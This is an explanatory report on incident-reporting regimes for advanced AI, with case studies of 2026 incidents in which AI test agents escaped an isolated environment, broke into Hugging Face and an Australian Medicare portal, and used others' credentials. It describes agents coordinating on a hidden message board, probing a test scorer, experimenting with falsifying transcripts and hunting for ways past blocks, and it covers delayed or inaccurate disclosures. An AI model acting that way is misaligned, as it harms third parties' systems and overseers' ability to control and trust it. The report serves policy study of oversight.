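# Incident reporting for advanced AI: what governments require, what developers disclose, and the US-China incident channel

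## What an incident reporting regime is and why it depends on the developer

An incident reporting regime is a set of rules and channels through which people who know of a harmful event report it to an institution responsible for preventing similar ones. Airlines, nuclear plants and drug makers have worked under such regimes for decades, but they are new for AI. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found that only China and the European Union had adopted a duty to report incidents with general-purpose AI as of July 2025. General-purpose AI means systems, such as chatbots, that can do many kinds of task. The peer-reviewed version (Wei and Heim, 2026) adds California and South Korea, as of November 2025.

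In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems hold much of the information about them.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

One set of definitions that governments can borrow comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that drafts common standards for its members. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, wrote it after a survey of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident, on their definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

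- injury to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to one of these harms. A serious incident is one that causes a graver form of them, such as a death or a disruption of infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards rather than as a separate category.

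Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI system to read prescriptions and print the dose on the label, and the system sometimes drops a decimal point, so that 2.5 milligrams becomes 25. Under the OECD's scheme, this fault is a hazard as long as it has harmed no one. If the pharmacist catches a wrong label at the counter, that near miss is still a hazard, and a serious one if ten times the dose of this drug could kill. If the pharmacist is busy and the patient takes the pills, the event becomes an incident if the patient vomits for a day and a serious incident if the patient dies. The software made the same error each time, but the category depended on how alert the pharmacist was and how much the patient's body could stand. The line between hazard and incident is therefore an awkward place to start a legal duty.

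Wei and Heim, by contrast, count both near misses and harm events as incidents, because both are events. The label caught at the counter is therefore an incident under their definition. They use the word "issue" for conditions that have not yet produced an event, and they distinguish two kinds. A hazard is a flaw or capability inside the system, and a situation is a hazard in a system that is somewhere it can hurt someone. They add that no consensus definition existed when they wrote and that theirs is not ready to be used in regulations without further work.

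The choice between the two schemes determines how many events a reporting regime covers. A law that requires companies to report "incidents" covers near misses like the label at the counter under one scheme but not the other. Near misses are probably most of what there is to report. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Nobody knows yet whether the proportions are similar for AI.

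### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine industries, from dams to pharmaceuticals, and identified seven choices that anyone setting up such a system has to make. The table below lists the options they found, with two of them applied to the pharmacy's software.

| Choice | Options | Two ways to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | learning; accountability | The authority studies the misread dose so that other pharmacies can avoid it, or it fines the supplier |
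| Who reports and who receives | users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | The supplier reports to the medicines regulator, or the patient's doctor does |
| Type of incident | safety; rights; security | The rules cover wrong doses only, or also a hacker who tampers with the software |
| Whether harm has occurred | hazard; situation; near miss; harm event | Only a sick patient triggers a report, or a label caught at the counter does too |
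| Enforcement | mandatory; voluntary | The supplier pays a penalty for silence, or it reports by choice and gets limited protection from liability |
| Anonymity | open; confidential; anonymous | Everyone who reads the report sees who sent it, or only a trusted office does |
| What happens after a report | sharing; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action | An inspector goes through the supplier's records, or the authority publishes the report and leaves it there |

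The choices constrain one another. Learning from mistakes requires people to volunteer them, and people are reluctant to do so when the office receiving the report can fine them. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, though one could in theory, and they suggest building separate systems for the two goals. The most common combinations they found reflect this tension. Mandatory systems usually require companies to report severe harm to a regulator, while near misses are more often reported voluntarily, sometimes to an agency that has no power to punish.

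Proposals for AI have tended to skip these decisions. Of 30 articles on AI incident reporting that Wei and Heim checked against their list, three addressed all seven. Eighteen did not say whether reporting would be compulsory, and 13 left out who would send the reports, who would receive them, or both. Wei and Heim's own cases are mostly American, and their framework largely leaves out security incidents. They also did not try to work out whether reporting is worthwhile compared with other ways of governing AI, so the framework is more useful as a checklist for reading reporting laws than as an argument for them.

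### Reporting, sharing and responding

Three activities often go under the same name. Reporting runs one way, from someone who knows about an event to an authority above them, in a set form. Sharing runs in several directions among equals, for instance developers who warn one another about a fault they have all inherited, and it can be as informal as a phone call. Responding is whatever people do to stop the harm. In the pharmacy's case the supplier reports when it files a form with the medicines regulator. It shares when it tells rival suppliers about the decimal point. It responds when it switches the software off and has somebody ring the patients. (A fourth word, disclosure, is best kept for telling the public.)

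Wei and Heim found writers on AI using "reporting", "sharing" and "disclosure" interchangeably. They set emergency response aside because, they argue, it needs a sharply different design. That seems right, since an emergency line has to work at any hour on warnings that are only partly understood, while a system for learning can wait for a careful account of causes.

A good reporting system does not determine what a government does with a report. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, drew up a standard reporting form for the OECD and explicitly left out guidance on preventive or corrective action. The lack of guidance is greater at the international level. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for deciding when a detected incident should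 be escalated beyond national handling.

### The reporting clock

A reporting clock sets how much time is allowed for a report and when that time starts. The start is easy to overlook and can matter more. If a law allows ten days, and the pharmacy's software prints the wrong label on 1 March but the supplier only finds out on 20 March, the deadline depends on which date starts the clock. A clock that starts at the event runs out on 11 March, nine days before the supplier knows about the error, while one that starts at discovery runs until 30 March.

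A reporting deadline that runs from the event gives companies a strong reason to monitor their systems closely. But it also puts an honest company in breach over an incident it could not have known about, and a company that is already late may decide not to report. A deadline that runs from discovery is fairer, though it gives more time to companies that monitor less closely, because they discover incidents later. The authority also has to take the discovery date largely on trust, since the evidence is in the company's own messages and records.

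The reporting deadline also depends on what counts as discovery. Discovery could mean an automatic alert, an engineer's suspicion, or the lawyers' agreement on what happened, and weeks can separate the first from the last. A law can reduce this delay by counting from when the company has reason to believe that an incident took place, though this leaves some room for argument about what was reasonable.

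Wei and Heim suggest requiring companies to file a short report soon after discovering a severe incident and allowing them to amend it as they investigate. The first report lets officials decide whether they need to act, without requiring the company to explain a complex system within a few days. This phased approach makes the length of the deadline less important, but the deadline still starts only when the company discovers the incident.

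In the OECD's form, Perset and colleagues list 29 items for a report and make seven compulsory. The date the incident first occurred is optional, and there is no separate item for when anyone found out about it. This is defensible for a form that any member of the public may fill in, but an authority that relied on it could not work out how long a company had waited to report the incident.

### Why the developer usually knows first

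Most of the above would apply to any product. With AI, however, one company can hold more of the evidence, especially if it is a frontier developer, meaning a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Statutes identify frontier developers by the amount of computation they use to train a model, and "large" frontier developers by their revenue as well.

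These companies increasingly build agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. When an agent runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can log every command it issues. If the agent breaks into someone else's server, as OpenAI's agents did at the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the server's owner sees traffic from an intruder but may be unable to tell whether the intruder is a person or a model, or whose model it is. Wei and Heim point out that detecting an incident and attributing it to a particular AI system are separate problems. The developer usually holds the logs needed for attribution.

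The imbalance is worse for unreleased models. Both the OECD's definitions and Wei and Heim's allow for incidents while a company is still training or testing a model, when there are no customers to complain and no outside researchers have tried it. Flaws that have not yet hurt anyone are even harder to see from outside, because they come to light only through deliberate tests such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The developer commonly runs or pays for those tests and keeps the results.

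The public record is thin by comparison. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, as Perset and colleagues describe it, collects its cases from reputable news outlets, so it can contain only incidents that journalists have reported. NRAT, a Ukrainian research portal, likewise writes in its summary of a 2026 OECD paper that court rulings and press reports give a partial picture of which incidents took place.

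The developer is not always the first to learn of an incident. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download and run, it has no logs of what other people do with it and may learn of an incident from the news. Once a product is on the market, doctors, shopkeepers and users notice problems that its maker cannot. Even then, companies tend to hear of problems before the government does. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer, and 10% to a government agency.

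### Noticing, classing, telling, checking

Information about an event inside a developer's systems passes through four steps before it reaches a government, and it can be lost at any of them.

First, somebody at the developer has to *notice* that something happened. Full logs of an agent's actions do not guarantee this, because they are useful only if a person reads them or an alarm picks out the right line, and agents can produce far more text than anyone has time to read. A duty to report does little to help developers notice incidents unless it comes with a duty to monitor.

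*Classing* is deciding whether the event meets the reporting threshold, the test that makes a report compulsory. The company usually classes its own events, and the wording of the threshold leaves room for interpretation. Under the OECD's definition, a disruption of infrastructure is serious only if it is irreversible, so a company could argue that a power cut repaired within a day does not qualify on that ground. Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide what "serious" means.

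Companies do use such leeway. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers who told the American road safety regulator that a problem was unrelated to safety; one later recalled its cars over the same problem. They also cite research on American data breach laws, some of which exempted breaches of encrypted data. Companies relied on this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

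At the third step, *telling*, the company knows that it has a reportable event and still has to send the report. Fear of liability is among the most common reasons for holding back. Lawmakers have two main tools, penalties for not reporting and safe harbours. Penalties deter a company only if it thinks someone might find out. Safe harbours limit how an authority or a court may use a report against whoever made it.

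That possibility depends on the last step, *checking*, in which the authority can test a report, or the absence of one, against something other than the developer's word. It might audit the company's records, question its staff, or compare its account with the victim's. Wei and Heim point out that developers have been reluctant to share technical details of their models. Firms that expect a lawsuit also sometimes keep fewer records on purpose, which leaves less for an auditor to examine. If the authority cannot check, it cannot tell whether a year without reports means that no incidents occurred or that the developer missed them, decided that they did not count, or withheld them.

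## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: who knew what, and when

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off safeguards that its commercial models carry for the test. It meant the agents to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they got out, reached the internet, and took credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to do this, and according to OpenAI, nobody at OpenAI knew about it for another week.

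Each of the two companies held part of the evidence, and both have published dated accounts. If the dates are accurate, readers can trace who knew what almost day by day.

### Two statements, five days apart

The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), is dated 16 July. Earlier that week the company's own alarm system had flagged a break-in, and its staff had reconstructed the intruder's steps from more than 17,000 recorded events. Dubach's summary of the technical timeline that Hugging Face later published gives 13 July as the day the company shut the intruder out.

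Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was a system of AI agents, but not which model ran them. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked past its safeguards or an open model with no restrictions, but both guesses were wrong. The company had also reported the break-in to law enforcement, so officials first heard of the incident from the victim, whose account did not name a developer.

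Hugging Face needed some skill to learn even this much. It first tried commercial models for the analysis, but their providers' safeguards blocked the attack logs, so it ran an open model on its own machines instead. A smaller victim might have learned only that something had broken in.

According to the technical report it published in August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected. On 19 July an alarm flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the test. They still saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation.

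OpenAI raised the alarm of 19 July without Hugging Face's help, and the credentials would have led it to Hugging Face anyway. But the companies needed both sets of records to establish that they were investigating the same event.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had driven the incident, naming GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, and "an even more capable pre-release model". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported this the same day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

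### What the later accounts changed

OpenAI called its July findings preliminary and at first added little to them. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the incident, and the next day the company promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Short updates followed on 28 and 29 July, and then a presentation at Black Hat, a security conference. OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August. The same day, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published 91 pages of their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

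The "pre-release model" turned out to be a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. The prototype carried out most of the activity, and Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the outside team, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5%. Only a few OpenAI staff used the prototype, so no customer or outside tester could have warned anyone about it.

The July statement did not give the number of agents involved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) put it at about 1,200. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

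OpenAI had also written in July that the models were trying to get the solutions to their test. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, days before the attack. The agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and the attack seemed to METR to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that many agents continued even though they already had the right answer. An official who had read only OpenAI's July statement might have concluded that hiding the answers better would prevent a repeat.

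The update of 28 July said the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services, using credentials already exposed on the internet. It also listed a few more accounts affected in other tests. In August OpenAI disclosed that the agents had then gained administrator control of a cluster of machines on its own research network on 19 July.

None of this necessarily means that OpenAI was hiding anything in July, when it had known of its part for only a day. But a government that received the 21 July statement as its incident report would have known who was responsible, while details of the intrusion's scale, motive and reach would have been missing or wrong. Wei and Heim suggest a short first report with later amendments, which fits this case well as long as someone makes sure the amendments are submitted.

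### Noticing and classing: the warnings from May onwards

The largest addition in August was about the weeks before the attack, when OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The table lists OpenAI's dates beside Hugging Face's.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI |
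| 27 June | A security alert picks up agents scanning the research network | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that someone has taken control of an internal server | OpenAI's security team, which repairs it; tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Nobody, by OpenAI's account |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, but not whose agents they are |
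| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its statement | The public, without OpenAI's name |
| 19 July | An alarm goes off about activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI's security team, which sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its statement | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their reports | The public, now with a full account of May and June |

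It would be too simple to say that OpenAI failed to notice. People there noticed three times before the attack, and the trouble was that what they saw did not add up to anything in the mind of someone who could act on it. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July. Yet its own technical report has responders linking the alert of 27 June to agents who were using that server as an improvised message board. So the fact had reached the on-call staff eight days earlier, and an internal team about a month before that. (OpenAI says it is still reviewing how this happened.)

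Most of the damage came from how the incident was classified. On 5 July the security team opened an incident and handled it competently as a compromised server. It took the machine offline, withdrew credentials, and on 6 July told the software's maker about the flaw that the agents had used. But it did not treat the agents' conduct as the problem. It let the tests start again on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet by another route. OpenAI says such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. That is plausible, and a bit alarming, because a legal reporting threshold relies on this kind of internal classification, and a company that files an event under server maintenance will not report it to a regulator.

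OpenAI is drawing up a severity scale for misbehaviour by its models, with rules on who must be told and who may stop a test. It is also building a mechanism to end tests automatically if on-call staff do not answer an alert. OpenAI claims that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. No outsider has reported testing this claim. OpenAI also tuned the monitor it used for its review with hindsight, which weakens the claim if the deployed system has the same tuning.

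### Telling: one day or eight weeks

OpenAI's defence is that it acted quickly once it knew. On 20 July it found that its agents were connected to the break-in, and it told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. No law clearly required it to tell either. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) judged that existing state laws arguably did not cover the event, and California's emergency services office later took the same view of California's law. Arnold and Llerena also point out that companies that volunteer information draw more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, so disclosure exposed OpenAI to more scrutiny than silence would have.

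Critics respond that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. The July statement obscured this slightly by crediting OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. The team did raise an alarm, but it concerned OpenAI's own systems and came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that when OpenAI knew remains an open question. He believes the company had red flags and "continued business as usual".

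Both sides have their facts right but disagree about when to start counting. OpenAI's delay was one day if counted from when it made the connection, two days from the alarm of 19 July, ten days from the start of the break-in, and eight weeks from late May. Under a reporting law that counted from the connection, OpenAI would not have been late.

The eight-week count is unfair in one respect, because the May events were a near miss, or something close to one, and not a break-in. Agents had reached the internet against OpenAI's intentions and used other people's exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this led to the July attack, but its July statements left these events out. METR notes that OpenAI spoke of the May message boards in its Black Hat presentation. OpenAI gave the full account on 26 August, three months after the events,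 and concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It disclosed the harm quickly but took much longer to disclose the warnings, which is roughly what Wei and Heim's survey of other industries would lead one to expect.

It is unclear whether OpenAI told any government before it told the public. KQED, citing Bloomberg, reports that a spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. KQED's version of the statement includes no agency names or dates.

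### Checking: what the outside investigators could see

OpenAI voluntarily gave outside researchers access and set the terms. On 29 July it agreed with METR and Redwood on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had originally planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000, to review the material.

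That material comprised about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them extremely long, and a copy of the main message board. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. To test whether the transcripts were complete, it picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded from this that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The figures of 1,200 and 700 agents are therefore based on raw records rather than OpenAI's summary of them.

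There was a good deal the team could not verify. It had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not run the prototype that had led the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. The records were also open to some doubt, because the agents had experimented with falsifying their transcripts. METR found small, obvious tests of the technique in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the machines that held it. METR thinks the agents probably did not alter the board but cannot rule that out. The team's three members could not read that much text, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken a small part in the attack. METR warns that these agents made mistakes and that it has probably not caught them all.

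The limits on scope matter more than any of this for the question of who knew what. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the sightings in May and the alarm of 19 July. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before it came out or check its claims, so nearly every entry in the table above about what OpenAI's staff knew depends on OpenAI's word alone. In July, Arnold and Llerena had asked whether there had been similar incidents beforehand, how long detection took and how quickly OpenAI alerted those affected. By the end of August, OpenAI had answered all three questions, but there were no answers from any other source.

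OpenAI could also remove any non-public information beyond the general terms of the engagement. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the report. METR also acknowledges that the authors did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their editing decisions. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that no other industry would call such a report independent. That seems too harsh on the findings about the agents, which anyone with the same transcripts could contest, but it is a fair description of OpenAI's power over the investigation.

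METR has asked for a fuller investigation in which outsiders could run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

### Investigations with legal force

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a joint letter from fifteen states. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), the state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion and warned that it may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They also wanted OpenAI to halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests, as Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve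 records* reported.

A preservation demand produces no information by itself, but it makes later checking possible and addresses the habit Wei and Heim describe of keeping fewer records when a lawsuit seems likely. Alabama, one of the fifteen, went further on 21 August by announcing a subpoena, which OpenAI cannot decline as it could have declined METR (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

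California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also opened an investigation, Mission Local confirms. Unlike the other investigators, he had in October 2025 cleared OpenAI's restructuring, in which its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation controlled by its non-profit parent. The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). They bind OpenAI to security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item that relays POLITICO's reporting. Bonta can therefore ask whether OpenAI kept its commitments, even if the intrusion met no reporting threshold. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", which suggests that some officials in California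 were following it well before the August reports.

Members of Congress have also demanded key records from OpenAI, but with little success as of September, according to Mission Local. The internal messages from late May, the on-call notes from 27 June and the incident file from 5 July would probably settle the dispute over timing.

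## The Australian Medicare portal and other incidents disclosed late

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company searched its earlier training and test runs for similar behaviour. By 12 August 2026, its security team had recorded that an experimental model had broken into a Services Australia website almost two months earlier. Services Australia runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agency had not noticed the break-in, and OpenAI did not tell it until 10 September.

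The delay is unusually easy to trace because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline in Australian time based on these documents.

### What the agent did

OpenAI had asked the model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, it turned to Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for aggregate figures. According to the Ukrainian news site BZH Life, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said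 that the portal repeatedly blocked the model, which kept looking for another way in.

The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It listed files, read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

The portal is separate from the systems that handle individual Medicare claims, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. OpenAI's review also found activity at the Institute, the Victorian Department of Health and the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, again without access to individual medical or crime records. Albanese later called the direct implications minor. A reporting threshold based on injury or destruction would therefore probably have excluded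 the case, even though an AI agent had run its own instructions on a government server.

### From OpenAI's records to the prime minister's office

At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff first saw the email at 2.12 pm the next day, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated the impact low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September.

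The Australian government therefore added nine days to the delay. OpenAI made that more likely by its choice of inbox and by sending a message that read like a routine tip about a software flaw. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had already recorded the breach by then.

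The government was also slow to tell the public. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Albanese announced the breach six days later while in New York, on 24 September Australian time, and complained about how long OpenAI had taken, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

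By Australian dates, the notice of 10 September came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI recorded the breach 54 days after it happened, and the notice followed 29 days later. News reports usually date the breach to 18 June, which is the American date, and counting from then gives 84 days.

If a law had required OpenAI to report within ten days of the event, the deadline would have been 29 June, more than six weeks before OpenAI is known to have recorded the breach. If the ten days had run from discovery, the deadline would have been 22 August, and OpenAI's email would have been 19 days late. OpenAI would have met that deadline only if "discovery" meant the end of its investigation rather than the first record of the breach.

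### What OpenAI told the inquiry

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon opened with an apology and conceded that the company's response "was not good enough".

The committee asked why OpenAI had waited. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported Kwon's answer that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and had since learned to inform them even with partial information. He also agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. He said OpenAI had found no cybersecurity events involving Australian websites beyond those already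 public.

The notice was unreliable despite the extra weeks. The September email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. According to Anews, the apology OpenAI published at the end of the month said the model had accessed credentials, among other things. Whoever runs the server needs to know this, because stolen credentials have to be replaced. An early warning, sent before the facts were settled, would have served Services Australia better than a late one with this reassurance.

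Kwon promised immediate notices and regular updates in future. OpenAI is using AI models to review around 50 petabytes of data from its agents' tests since November 2025, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. He said it would report any such activity within days. The committee could not check either company's account against that company's logs.

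### Why Australia had no right to be told

Both companies told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Data breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to notify, on the assumption that it will find out first. In this case, the company behind the intruder knew about the breach while the organisation that held the data did not.

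OpenAI was also a foreign company testing an unreleased model in-house. Even if American law had required it to report, the report would have gone to an American authority, and Australia would have depended on that authority to pass it on. Governments can agree to warn each other, but no such agreement entitled Australia to this information.

Existing criminal law did not fill the gap. According to HeadTopics, the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

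On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the case. Albanese said they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The reporting would cover cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that a model's developer did not intend. The review also recommended exploring safe harbours for developers who promptly report incidents and near misses. It suggested a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

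The government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It intends to introduce the bill in 2027 but has not said how many days companies will have. It has also kept the full review secret, so the public still has no official explanation of why the portal's defenders missed the breach.

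### Anthropic, Meta, Google and the American agencies

Other developers also disclosed incidents late. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests going back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta followed with a disclosure on 5 August. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Meta and Anthropic among companies that reported such incidents months after they happened.

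In May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to BZH Life. Google confirmed this in September, after a press report. The company might have disclosed the incident without that report, but it did not choose the timing.

On 25 September, one day after the Medicare announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. They had used public information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, and from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC credentials or changed SEC data, according to WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*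 (2026) reported that agents had also posted SEC information elsewhere on the internet without being told to, and had found developer keys for Department of Education data. OpenAI warned the agencies involved.

These incidents look much milder than the Medicare breach, since the agents apparently obtained only public data. But Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported on the same day that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried, crudely and unsuccessfully, to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. The department said it had found no evidence that its website or databases were affected.

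In another case, OpenAI found on 25 May that a model had used someone's exposed access key without permission while answering a question about earnings in a Californian county, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 16 September, along with five other reports of unexpected behaviour.

All dates in the table are in 2026, and the Medicare row uses Australian dates.

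| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to victim | Publication | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government | 83 from event to notice; 97 from event to publication |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | 91 to 120 from the earliest event to publication |
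| Meta's disclosure | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | Unknown |
| Gemini test (Google) | May | Unknown | Unknown | September, after a press report | At least 93 from event to publication |
| US government sites (OpenAI) | Summer | Unknown | Unknown | 25 September | Unknown |
| Exposed key, California (OpenAI) | Unknown | 25 May | Unknown | 16 September | 114 from discovery to publication |

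The column for notice to the victim is nearly empty, although victims would care about that date most. Only the Medicare case has all four dates, partly because an Australian senator asked the government for its documents.

### Slow to notice, or slow to tell

In the Medicare case, OpenAI didn't know about the breach for the first 54 days, then took another 29 to disclose it. A strict duty to report could have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54. To find the breach sooner, OpenAI would have had to check what its agents were doing on the internet during the tests or soon after. It evidently could find the breach once it looked, but it began looking only after the Hugging Face incident.

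OpenAI told Hugging Face much sooner, on the day it made the connection. One plausible reason is that Hugging Face had already announced a break-in and was looking for whoever was responsible. Services Australia was not looking for anyone, so OpenAI could delay without much risk that somebody else would disclose the incident first.

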